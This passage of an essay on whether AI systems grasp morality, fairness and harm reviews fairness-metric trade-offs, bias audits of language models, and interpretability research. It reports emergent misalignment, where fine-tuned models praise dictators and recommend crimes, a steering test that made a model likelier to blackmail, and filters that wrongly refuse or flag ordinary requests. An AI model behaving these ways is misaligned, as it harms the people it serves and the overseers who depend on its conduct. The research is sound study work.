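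This is good evidence that the directions affect what a model says about morality, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that models have no moral concepts at all. It doesn't show that they can tell right from wrong. The comparison scenarios described breaches of other moral concerns or of social conventions, so a direction found this way separates unfairness from, say, disloyalty or bad manners, but may not separate a fair refusal from an unfair one. Similarly, a clerk can sort the association's complaints into "fairness" and "damp" without knowing which tenants are right. To test the housing system, the developer would need pairs of refusals that differ only in whether they are fair, and would then have to check whether altering the resulting direction changed the scores as well as the answers to a questionnaire.

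*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports how similar the directions of six linear probes are, with one probe for each moral concern, including liberty. Similarity is measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.26, so the concerns overlap but don't merge into a single detector of moral content.

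The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty group together, apart from loyalty, authority and sanctity. The probes did not show this grouping, and the pattern seemed to follow how words occur together in text. But the test could not have met the usual standard of a one-in-twenty chance of arising by luck. Six concerns can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect result would have had a one-in-ten chance.

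The same paper reports probes for dilemmas in which two concerns conflict. The directions for the two concerns accounted for part of the dilemma's direction, 2.7 times as much as the directions for mismatched pairs did, but most of it was specific to the conflict. The paper interprets this as the model representing the tension itself rather than an answer settled in advance. If that is right, a model choosing between an applicant who needs a flat urgently and another who has waited longer may represent the conflict between need and waiting time as well as the two concerns. A probe alone can't establish that the model uses this information to choose.

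### Which of Hills's abilities the tests reach

Most of these results are relevant to only one or two of the six abilities that Hills thinks moral understanding requires. The moral Turing test, the essays in MoReBench and the answers about Heinz all involve explaining a verdict in one's own words. Models do well at this, but it is also easy to imitate. None of the tests isolates the ability to follow someone else's explanation, which would be easy to check by asking a model to apply a reason it had just been given.

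Libert and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model can get from a reason to a verdict. In some versions of their scenarios, they added facts that left only one acceptable action, such as the elderly customer's representative asking for the more expensive plan. Models varied a great deal. In a scenario about a financial firm's data policy, GPT-5.4 always chose correctly when the facts left one acceptable action, but its choices were erratic when they didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often kept disclosing details of the policy even after the firm's lawyers said the documents contained errors. The rewordings and the ladders test whether a model reaches the right verdict again in a similar case, and models are weaker at this.

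Writing a rubric comes closest to testing whether a model can find the reason for a verdict, but the model doesn't start from a verdict. It can list twenty considerations without being able to identify which one makes the act wrong. The experiments on internal features test whether a model has the concepts that the six abilities require, which is more basic than having any of the abilities.

That leaves the last two abilities on Hills's list largely untested. The association could give the system the applicant's whole file, say only that refusing her was unfair, and ask why. Then it could do the same with the file of someone refused over a brother's debts, to see whether the system identifies the debts or just lists everything in the file that sounds regrettable.

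## Whether AI systems grasp fairness or only meet measures of it

Almost everyone agrees that it is unfair to judge an applicant by her brother's debts. Harder cases divide people, partly because people mean different things by "fair". One caseworker may think a fair system applies the same rules to everyone (equal treatment). Another may want more of the flats to go to people in the greatest need (fair shares). A third may care most about whether applicants get a reason for a refusal and a chance to correct mistakes in their files (fair procedure). A lottery would satisfy the first caseworker but not the second, because it ignores need.

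Engineers often use "fairness" in a fourth way, to mean a statistical property of a system's outputs, such as equal error rates for two groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* denies that algorithms have their own kind of fairness. It says research on the subject has "a hole at its very center" because scholars rarely explain what they think fairness requires.

### Two measures that conflict

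Much of this research began with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. COMPAS's developer replied that a given score was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because they concern different measures of fairness.

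Suppose the housing system flags applicants it predicts will miss rent, and let Y = 1 mean that an applicant would miss it. Equal predictive value requires P(Y = 1 | flagged) to be the same in each group, so flags are right equally often. Equal false-positive rates require P(flagged | Y = 0) to be the same, so applicants who would pay are equally likely to be flagged by mistake. The first measure is a share of everyone flagged, and the second is a share of everyone who would pay.

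Two hypothetical groups each have 1,000 applicants. In both, the system flags 80% of those who would miss rent, and 80% of the applicants it flags would miss rent. The groups differ only in their base rates, the share of applicants who would miss rent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss rent | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
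| Share of good payers with a flag | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants with a flag | 50% | 20% |
| Share of unflagged applicants who would miss rent | 20% | 5% |

A good payer in group A is four times as likely to get a flag as a good payer in group B. This follows from the arithmetic, whatever the system's inner workings. If p is a group's base rate, r the share of non-payers the system catches and v the share of its flags that are right, then

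false-positive rate = r × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

With r and v both at 0.8, the false-positive rate is 0.2 × p/(1 − p), which is 20% for group A and 5% for group B. The developer could instead require a 20% false-positive rate in both groups while still catching 80% of non-payers. The system would then flag 160 people in group B wrongly and another 160 correctly, so half of its flags in that group would be wrong.

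Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that criteria like these cannot all hold when base rates differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. Because calibrated scores match real frequencies, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who would miss rent. Let x be the average score of good payers and y the average score of people who would miss rent, and suppose each is the same in both groups. Then for each group

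(1 − p)x + py = p

This gives x = 1 − y for group A and x = (1 − y)/4 for group B. Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, meaning the system predicts everyone perfectly. A better model can reduce the conflict, but the conflict ends only if the model is perfect or the base rates are equal.

### Why meeting a measure is not understanding fairness

Philosophers disagree about which rows of the table matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brian Hedden thinks that calibration within each group is the only statistical measure fairness requires, because otherwise the same score would mean different things for different people. The housing system fails this test, since an applicant without a flag has a 20% chance of missing rent in group A and a 5% chance in group B. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King think that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they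 look at the ratio of wrong flags to missed non-payers. That ratio is one to one in both groups, so their measure gives no sign of unfairness here, though good payers in group A might still think the system is unfair.

To choose between measures, the association needs facts that aren't in the table, including what happens after a flag and why group A misses more rent. If a flagged applicant loses a flat, a wrong flag seriously harms someone who would have paid, which is a strong reason to care about false positives. If a flag only leads to a phone call from a benefits adviser, a wrong one wastes ten minutes, and missing someone who needed the call is the worse mistake. If group A misses more rent because the council pays their housing benefit late, an accurate score penalises them for the council's delay.

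A system can also meet a fairness measure without understanding fairness or even using information about who pays rent. If it flagged one applicant in five at random, it would flag 20% of good payers and 20% of non-payers in both groups, so its error rates would be the same for each.

This argument holds even if some measures are better than others. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) defends equal predictive value as the single criterion of a fair computational procedure, and treats the just distribution of benefits as a separate matter. If that is right, it is because of an argument about how procedures ought to treat people, and a classifier can meet the criterion without representing any part of that argument.

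### What disappears when a social setting becomes data

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, go further and argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as a court or an employer, and that software can be fair only as part of one. They describe several "traps" for engineers who ignore the system around their software. For example, a developer may guarantee equal error rates for a risk score, but judges follow such scores only some of the time. Likewise, if the association's caseworker double-checks the flags of applicants who remind her of herself and accepts the rest, her refusals could be unequal even if the flags were not.

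They also argue that a formula loses three features of fairness. First, fairness can be procedural. An employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical. Second, fairness depends on context, because people constantly draw distinctions and only social knowledge shows which ones are wrongful. Third, fairness is contestable. Laws and norms change through public argument, and writing a definition into code cuts that argument short.

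Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks that statistical measures of fairness are useful at best as warning signs. He points out that vendors of hiring software advertise passing bias audits but don't let outsiders test whether their products predict job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could treat every group alike and still be a bad way to choose employees.

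Understanding fairness doesn't seem to require knowing the correct definition. People also disagree about fairness, so hardly anyone would understand it by that standard, including the philosophers who disagree about the table. But a system must still be able to take part in the disagreement by giving reasons and noticing when they don't apply. A classifier that has only income and past arrears to work with can't do that, while a language model can at least state the reasons. It can explain why a wrong refusal is worse than an unnecessary phone call, and models list most of the considerations that philosophers list about moral cases. They also have internal features for fairness as a topic. The next question is whether the reasons they can state affect how they treat people.

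### Audits that change only a name or a neighbourhood

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending out invented applications that differ only in a detail that signals the applicant's group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this test to 14 language models. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job postings, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name, and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5 (2023) said yes to candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, a slightly larger gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with large employers. None of the 13 later models reliably favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3 points.

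Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training reversed the gap. If so, developers reversed a preference without teaching the model that names are irrelevant, since a model that understood this would have no gap in either direction. However, the gaps are small. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest, gave both candidates the same answer in about 85% of pairs.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more recent models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* and found even less. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. A candidate's place in the list mattered about as much as any name did, or more. When four candidates had identical applications under different names, the models always ranked them equal and usually recognised the request as a test of fairness. But the models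 also always ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed, so these ties are weak evidence about race. A disguised version, which the models rarely described as a test, is better evidence, and it showed no reliable gap either.

A name is a weak signal, though, and real applications contain others. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés that differed in name, title, pronouns and stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Five mostly older models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording explained the rest. A model that ignored names could therefore still favour men because of the wording used to describe them.

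The test closest to the association's situation is in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), which used 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The researchers gave each application to four small models twice, once unchanged and once with the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when they carried the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood.

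The reasons the models gave reveal more than their decisions. Mistral 7B refused both versions at almost the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found little. But among the New York applications it refused in both versions, it gave the vague reason "Other" in 51.3% of cases when the neighbourhood was Hispanic and 7.7% when it was White. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history.

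Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to disregard the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points. Telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner and warning it that using neighbourhood demographics would be illegal raised the gap to 14.1. A person who understood the second instruction might not follow it perfectly, but would be unlikely to do worse because of it.

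These were small models, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the applications lacked details such as credit scores, which may have given the neighbourhood more influence than usual. They also used a prompt format that most of the models weren't trained on, which could have weakened the instructions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often the best current models do this. The association still has good reason to compare the system's explanations across postcodes, as well as its scores.

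The effect of a person's group on a model's answer can also depend on what else the person says. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven older models to recommend areas in four American cities to home buyers, and changed only the buyer's stated race. Some models recommended areas with more residents of the buyer's own race, a practice known in American fair-housing law as steering. Adding a preference, such as for a walkable or safe area, usually increased the number of models that did this, so a test without such preferences would have missed some of the steering.

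### Knowing when to treat groups differently

A system could pass all of these audits by ignoring group membership. That is often right, but it would be wrong if the association had one ground-floor flat and had to choose between a wheelchair user and someone who can easily climb stairs.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested whether models can tell when two groups should be treated differently and when they should be treated the same. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of each set, the right answer treats the groups differently. For example, a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Jews, and a shop that bans headwear may have to allow a hijab but not a baseball cap. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups the same. Four sets are about facts, including American law, and four are about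 values, such as which of two assumptions about people would be more harmful.

Let A be the number of different-treatment questions, out of 1,000, that a model gets right, and W the number of equal-treatment questions in which it wrongly singles out a group. The two scores are

difference awareness = A/1000

contextual awareness = A/(A + W)

A model that guesses scores about a third on both measures. One that always treats groups alike scores zero on the first, and one that always treats them differently does badly on the second.

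GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on tests of difference awareness and contextual awareness. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Prompts that told models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. Given such prompts, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was. These results are good evidence that the high scores on older tests came partly from models treating groups alike, even on plain questions of fact.

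The value questions are less conclusive. One set counts an answer as correct if it supports extra efforts to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would lose marks, even if she had thought carefully about fairness. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject the values behind a set, and they recommend against averaging scores across sets.

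In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They retested ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, on the value questions and split each question into two steps, so that the model first decided whether group membership mattered and then answered. On the affirmative-action set, this raised GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness from 76.8% to 89.7%.

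But the model's accuracy on the whole set fell from 60.4% to 51.9%, which means that its accuracy on the other half, the equal-treatment questions, fell from about 44% to about 14%. At the first step, the model decided that group membership mattered in 96.7% of cases, although by the benchmark it mattered in only half. The prompt mostly replaced one default with another. When the researchers supplied the benchmark's answer to the first step, accuracy rose to 85.9%, so the model could usually apply the distinction once it was given but could not reliably make it on its own.

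The two-step method worked better on the two sets about harmful stereotypes, where GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy rose from just under 60% to about 69%. The models also had to answer in a single token, without reasoning first, and to label each case "liberty" or "difference". These terms come from John Rawls's theory of justice and fit some of the questions awkwardly. A model that could reason before answering might do considerably better.

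Training can also help models judge when to treat groups differently. *DART* (2026) reports that further training raised a small model's accuracy on questions that test this, called difference-awareness questions, from 39.0% to 68.8%. But the researchers found that gains in accuracy could make the model's explanations more harmful, so that a correct answer could come with a prejudiced reason. They had to add a stage to repair the explanations.

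The association could test its system with one applicant who uses a wheelchair. The wheelchair should affect whether the system suggests her for the ground-floor flat, but not her risk score. If it affects both or neither, the system probably has a fixed rule about disability. If the system gets both right, and does as well with a deaf applicant who needs a visual fire alarm, it has at least some grasp of when a difference matters.

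## What harm is and how models represent it

Harming an applicant is different from treating her unfairly. A lottery for flats can be fair and still leave a family in a damp hostel. An applicant refused because of her postcode is treated unfairly, but she may suffer no harm if she finds a better flat the same week. We need to say what harm is before we can ask whether a system understands it.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. It holds that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off overall than she would have been without it. For example, a contractor who breaks a tenant's boiler harms her because she is cold when she would have been warm.

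Backup causes are a problem for this account. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. Bob would have lost his clubs either way, so the account implausibly implies that Alice didn't harm him. Richens and colleagues answer by looking at the direct effect of Alice's act. They hold Eve's behaviour fixed at what it actually was, stealing nothing, and ask how Bob would have done if Alice hadn't robbed him. He would still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

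This answer can't be applied mechanically, because somebody has to decide whether to count the worse outcome that an act prevented, and the causal structure doesn't settle that. Suppose a thief takes $1 from Bob, and this stops a more skilled thief from taking $2. Now suppose someone painlessly kills a captive who would otherwise have been tortured to death. Many people think the thief harmed Bob but the killer didn't harm the captive, even though the two cases have the same causal structure.

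The account also has trouble with failures to help. If Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but she hasn't harmed him. Richens and colleagues therefore compare an act with a default, which depends on what the person was obliged to do. Alice doesn't owe Bob any clubs, so the default is that she keeps them. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and refusing harms him.

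This seems right, but it means we often need to know what people owe one another before we can say who harmed whom. If the housing association's default is to give an applicant nothing, no refusal harms anyone. If its default is to follow its own allocation rules, refusing the applicant ranked first harms her, but refusing the one ranked fiftieth does not. A system therefore can't identify harmful refusals unless it can identify what applicants are entitled to.

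### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues use a medical example to show how harm differs from a bad outcome. Half of patients with a certain disease die if untreated. The first drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The second drug cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. If the second drug is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without treatment and patients who wouldn't, the results for 100 patients are as follows.

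| | First drug | Second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

The last row is the harm. Formally, the expected harm of a drug d is

P(Y₀ = 1, Y_d = 0)

where Y₀ is the patient's outcome without treatment, Y_d is the outcome with the drug, and 1 means survival. This is 0 for the first drug and 0.1 for the second. The second drug also saves more people who would have died, so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both.

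Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the first drug. They capture this preference by subtracting a penalty, λ times the expected harm, from the patient's expected utility, which here is his chance of survival. Any λ above zero favours the first drug. A patient who doesn't know which row he will end up in has an 80% chance of survival either way, so he might reasonably not care which drug he gets. But even someone who sets λ at zero should agree that the drugs differ in whom they kill.

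Researchers can't detect this difference from survival figures alone. Nobody can both take a drug and not take it, so a trial shows only that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it. Of every 100 patients who take the drug, 50 would have lived without it, but the drug could be killing anywhere from 0 to 20 of those 50. To narrow that range, researchers have to know something about how the drug works.

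A system can therefore predict outcomes perfectly without representing harm. The housing system's risk score estimates whether an applicant would miss rent if she got a flat. It doesn't measure what would happen to her if she didn't. If two applicants with the same score were turned down, one might spend a month on her sister's sofa and the other a winter in a car.

Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about systems that maximise an objective based only on the circumstances, what the system does and what happens afterwards. Under mild assumptions, for any such objective, there is some change in conditions after which the system will choose a needlessly harmful option, even if its developers retrain it. The theorem doesn't show that such a change is likely. It also concerns what a system aims for, so it doesn't show that a language model can't represent what would have happened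 otherwise. People often write about that ("if the ambulance had come sooner"), and a model could learn from it.

### Harm and harmful-looking text

Developers often use "harmful" more loosely, for requests that a model should refuse. The wording of a request doesn't always show whether it is harmful. A tenant who asks how to kill the pilot light on her boiler only wants to turn it off, while a man who politely asks which flat his former wife has moved to may be dangerous.

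In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues report that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, with a different direction in the model's activity for each. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction could make the model treat an innocent request as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make the model refuse without changing its assessment of the request. Models retrained to accept harmful requests still represented them as harmful. According to the researchers' online summary, a model may also refuse a request that it represents as harmless.

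A refusal is therefore poor evidence of what a model represents. If the housing chatbot won't answer the question about the pilot light, it may have misread the question, or read it correctly and refused anyway. Zhao and colleagues describe their result as evidence about models' "internal understanding of harmfulness", but this claims more than their experiments show, because a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones might mostly track their topic or wording. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, a study of an openly available model, found that different kinds of harmfulness have related but distinct directions. It also warns that such a direction can look accurate on familiar examples because it relies on superficial cues.

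A better test changes a fact and keeps the rest of the wording the same. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from a user who had taken a painkiller and wanted more, and varied only the dose. An internal feature for "terrified" was more active when the dose was dangerous, although the user said she felt great. The difference appeared in the later layers, after the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. This is one example, but the message contained no alarming words that could explain the difference.

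### From insecure code to praising dictators

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues accidentally found surprising evidence about how models represent wrongdoing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a narrow task) on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

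Insecure code and praise for dictators have almost nothing in common as text, but both are bad. The model may therefore have a general concept of wrongdoing, and the training may have turned it towards wrongdoing in general. A second experiment by Betley and colleagues seems to support this. When they presented the same code as material for a computer security course, the effect largely disappeared. The purpose of the code mattered, as it would to a person judging whether the programmer had done anything wrong.

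In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Because that version had much less safety training to lose, the result is evidence against the rival explanation suggested by the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that the narrow training merely erodes the model's earlier safety training.

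Wang and colleagues at OpenAI think the model takes on a character. They produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. When someone asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. The researchers compared the model's features before and after training and found one they call a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in other models to web texts about villains, domination and harmful acts.

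If this is right, the model has learned that the sort of character who sabotages code would also praise a dictator. That is a fairly general grouping of bad behaviour, and forming it takes a lot of knowledge about people. But it is closer to knowing a stereotype than to knowing why any of these things is wrong, because it is possible to predict what a bad character would say without having thought about what makes him bad.

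Nadaf's experiments suggest that some of this structure exists before the narrow training. He gave a 14-billion-weight model the same answers twice, describing the speaker once as dangerously reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how the model's activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, including code. When he removed this shared pattern during training on bad data, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow task, so the pattern may not be specific to broad misbehaviour. In Nadaf's model, training on the insecure code produced misaligned answers no more often than training on the same code presented as educational. This weakens the evidence that models in general respond to the purpose of the code.

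*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the idea that the model switches to an evil character. The researchers measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in the original model's activity. After training, the model's answers were more harmful on prompts closer to that data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The correlation probably overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result. But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activity before training could predict how it would behave afterwards.

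Similarity between prompts doesn't rule out a moral concept. Li and colleagues measured it in the model's own activity, where two prompts might be close partly because both invite bad behaviour. Their other results are harder to reconcile with a single concept of wrongdoing. When they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average, although the content was the same. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. This raised the second model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing a shared concept should have lowered it.

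Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with identical scores on the eight usual questions often differed a lot in which behaviours had become worse. One model hardly changed, possibly because the training method reached only part of its unusual architecture. The paper also cites studies in which harmless data made models behave worse, such as answers that express unpopular tastes like a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

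It is also unclear why good behaviour can return so quickly. Wang and colleagues restored it with about 200 harmless examples, possibly because the model's concept of good conduct was intact and easy to reactivate. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly quick recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in answer length.

These results make it likely that models link many kinds of bad behaviour to one another, often through the kind of person who would engage in them. They don't show that a model has a single concept of wrongdoing, let alone that it understands what makes an act wrong. The links still matter in practice. The housing developer trained its system on caseworkers' notes, and if some of those notes were contemptuous of tenants, the system might have learned other bad behaviour along with the tone. The developer could check by asking the system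 the same questions about unrelated subjects before and after that training.

### Whether understanding harm requires feeling

Sentimentalists, including David Hume, hold that moral judgment depends on feelings like sympathy and indignation. Applied to harm, this view implies that understanding it requires seeing that harmful events are bad for someone, as well as correctly telling them apart from harmless ones. People learn what it means for something to be bad for them from their own pain, cold and fear, and sympathy extends that understanding to others. On this view, a system that has never suffered would know which events people call harmful but wouldn't understand why anyone should care about them.

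This fits the view of some philosophers, mentioned by Chen and colleagues, that understanding requires something like conscious imagination. We can know that the Sun has 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth, but we understand it better after seeing the two represented by a bowling ball and a peppercorn. Perhaps a being without consciousness would lack that kind of understanding altogether. It might know every fact about eviction without understanding their significance.

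One objection to the sentimentalist view is that people understand pains they have never had. A man can be an excellent midwife, and a doctor who has never had a kidney stone can know how bad one is, what makes it worse and when a patient is playing it down. Sentimentalists can answer that the doctor has had other pains and can imagine a worse one, while a system without feelings has no pain to draw on. This is a good answer, because everyone who understands harm has suffered somehow. The human examples therefore show that no particular pain is necessary for understanding harm, but not that someone could understand it without having felt any.

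It helps to ask what the feeling is needed for. To apply the counterfactual account, a system has to know what would have happened otherwise and how good or bad each outcome is for the person. The first part doesn't seem to require feeling. For the second, the system could rely on what people say about their lives and what they would give up to avoid an outcome, much as the doctor relies on patients. This could work well for harms that people often describe. It would work less well for harms to people who seldom write about them, such as a tenant with dementia, and there a caseworker's sympathy might notice what the records leave out. So feeling may be a very useful way to detect harm without being part of what it is to understand it. A committed sentimentalist would say that this still leaves out why harm matters. (People with psychopathy, who may know what hurts others without minding,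 are a standard test case here, though they bear more directly on blame.)

Some recent work suggests that language models may have something like feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and used the model's activity on those stories to find a feature for each emotion. They tested the features on messages that didn't name an emotion. One came from someone who had been unemployed for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. The "desperate" feature became active on this message. The "loving" feature also became active just before the model replied, as it did for all twelve messages in that test.

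These features affect what the model does. Turning up "hostile" while the model considered an activity made it less likely to choose that activity, and turning up "blissful" made it more likely. In one test, turning up "desperate" made the model more likely to resort to blackmail. The "angry" feature was active in some refusals of harmful requests, such as a request for help designing a product to exploit children. This looks like indignation, but the researchers picked out these examples as interesting, and the examples don't show that the feature caused the refusals.

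Sofroniew and colleagues say that none of this implies that the model feels anything. The same features respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant itself. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that in living things an emotion reorganises attention, speeds up or slows down decisions and changes motivation. It argues that Claude's features alter the output without having these effects.

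Lazar asks whether a morally competent system without feelings would refute sentimentalism, or whether emotion-like features would support it if moral judgments turned out to depend on them. Researchers could test for this dependence by turning down the "desperate" and "afraid" features and checking whether the model still treats the eviction notice as more urgent than a dripping tap. If it did, those features would not be necessary for recognising that harm. Otherwise, the model's judgment would depend on something that plays part of the role of emotion, much as sentimentalists say moral judgment depends on emotion. But a sentimentalist who thinks moral judgment requires the feeling itself could accept either result, because neither would show whether the model feels anything.

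## Whether models know which facts and norms matter in a situation

A tenant writes to the association's chatbot: "I'll burn the flat down with you in it. Got this from Dean last night. Please can you change the locks?" The filter that screens messages for abuse detects the threat but attributes it to her instead of Dean, so it flags her as a danger to staff and suspends her account.

Most people would say that the filter ignored the context, which could mean the surrounding text, the situation, or the social norms that apply to it. The surrounding text includes "Got this from Dean". The situation is that a frightened woman wants her landlord's help, and people who threaten their landlord rarely ask for new locks. As for the norms, the association would normally write to every joint tenant about a change of locks, but if Dean is a joint tenant, writing to him could put her in danger, and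 a system that understood her message perfectly could still do it.

### What attention does with the surrounding text

Language models handle the surrounding text through attention, which lets each token take in information from others. For token i, the model gives every token j that it can draw on a weight:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the two tokens, and the weights for token i add up to 1. In most language models, a token's numbers can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the numbers for "I'll" can't change when Dean's name appears later. But the numbers for "this" can depend on the threat, and those for the tokens after "Dean" can depend on both the threat and the name, so a model can identify whose threat it is.

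Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and the tenant only mentions the threat. Models sometimes miss this difference. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested models on replies to hate speech, which often repeat a hateful phrase in order to reject it. GPT-4 mistook the mention for use 20% of the time. This confusion made false alarms more likely. Among replies to hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of those where it had confused use with mention, compared with 4.5% of the others. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

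GPT-4 is an old model, but some recent filters still make this mistake. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its filter sometimes treats mentioning a sensitive subject as endorsing harmful behaviour. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), researchers told models to flag only text that gives usable instructions for something harmful, but some still blocked requests that merely referred to a harmful procedure.

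Fixing the false alarm wouldn't be enough for the tenant. She needs someone to ring her, and a filter that only checks for abuse would then pass her message as harmless. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) describes a similar gap in child safety. Developers built their safety categories around what a model might be blamed for saying, so a child's report of harm by someone else doesn't fit any of them.

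Attention weights measure relevance only in the sense of what helped the model predict text and give answers that people preferred. This may often match what matters morally in a situation and which norms apply to it, but nothing in the formula guarantees that. Attention also covers only what is in the prompt. If Dean's name is on the tenancy agreement but nobody has shown the model the agreement, the model can't give that fact any weight.

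### The frame problem

Working out which facts to consider is an old difficulty in AI. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who were trying to make programs reason logically about the effects of actions, found that they also had to state what each action leaves unchanged. For example, they had to state that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They could need one such statement for every pair of action and fact, or 100,000 statements for 100 actions and 1,000 facts. They called this the frame problem. Logicians later found compact ways to say that things stay the same unless something changes them, but philosophers use the name for the broader question of how anything can tell which of its beliefs are relevant to what it is about to do without checking them all.

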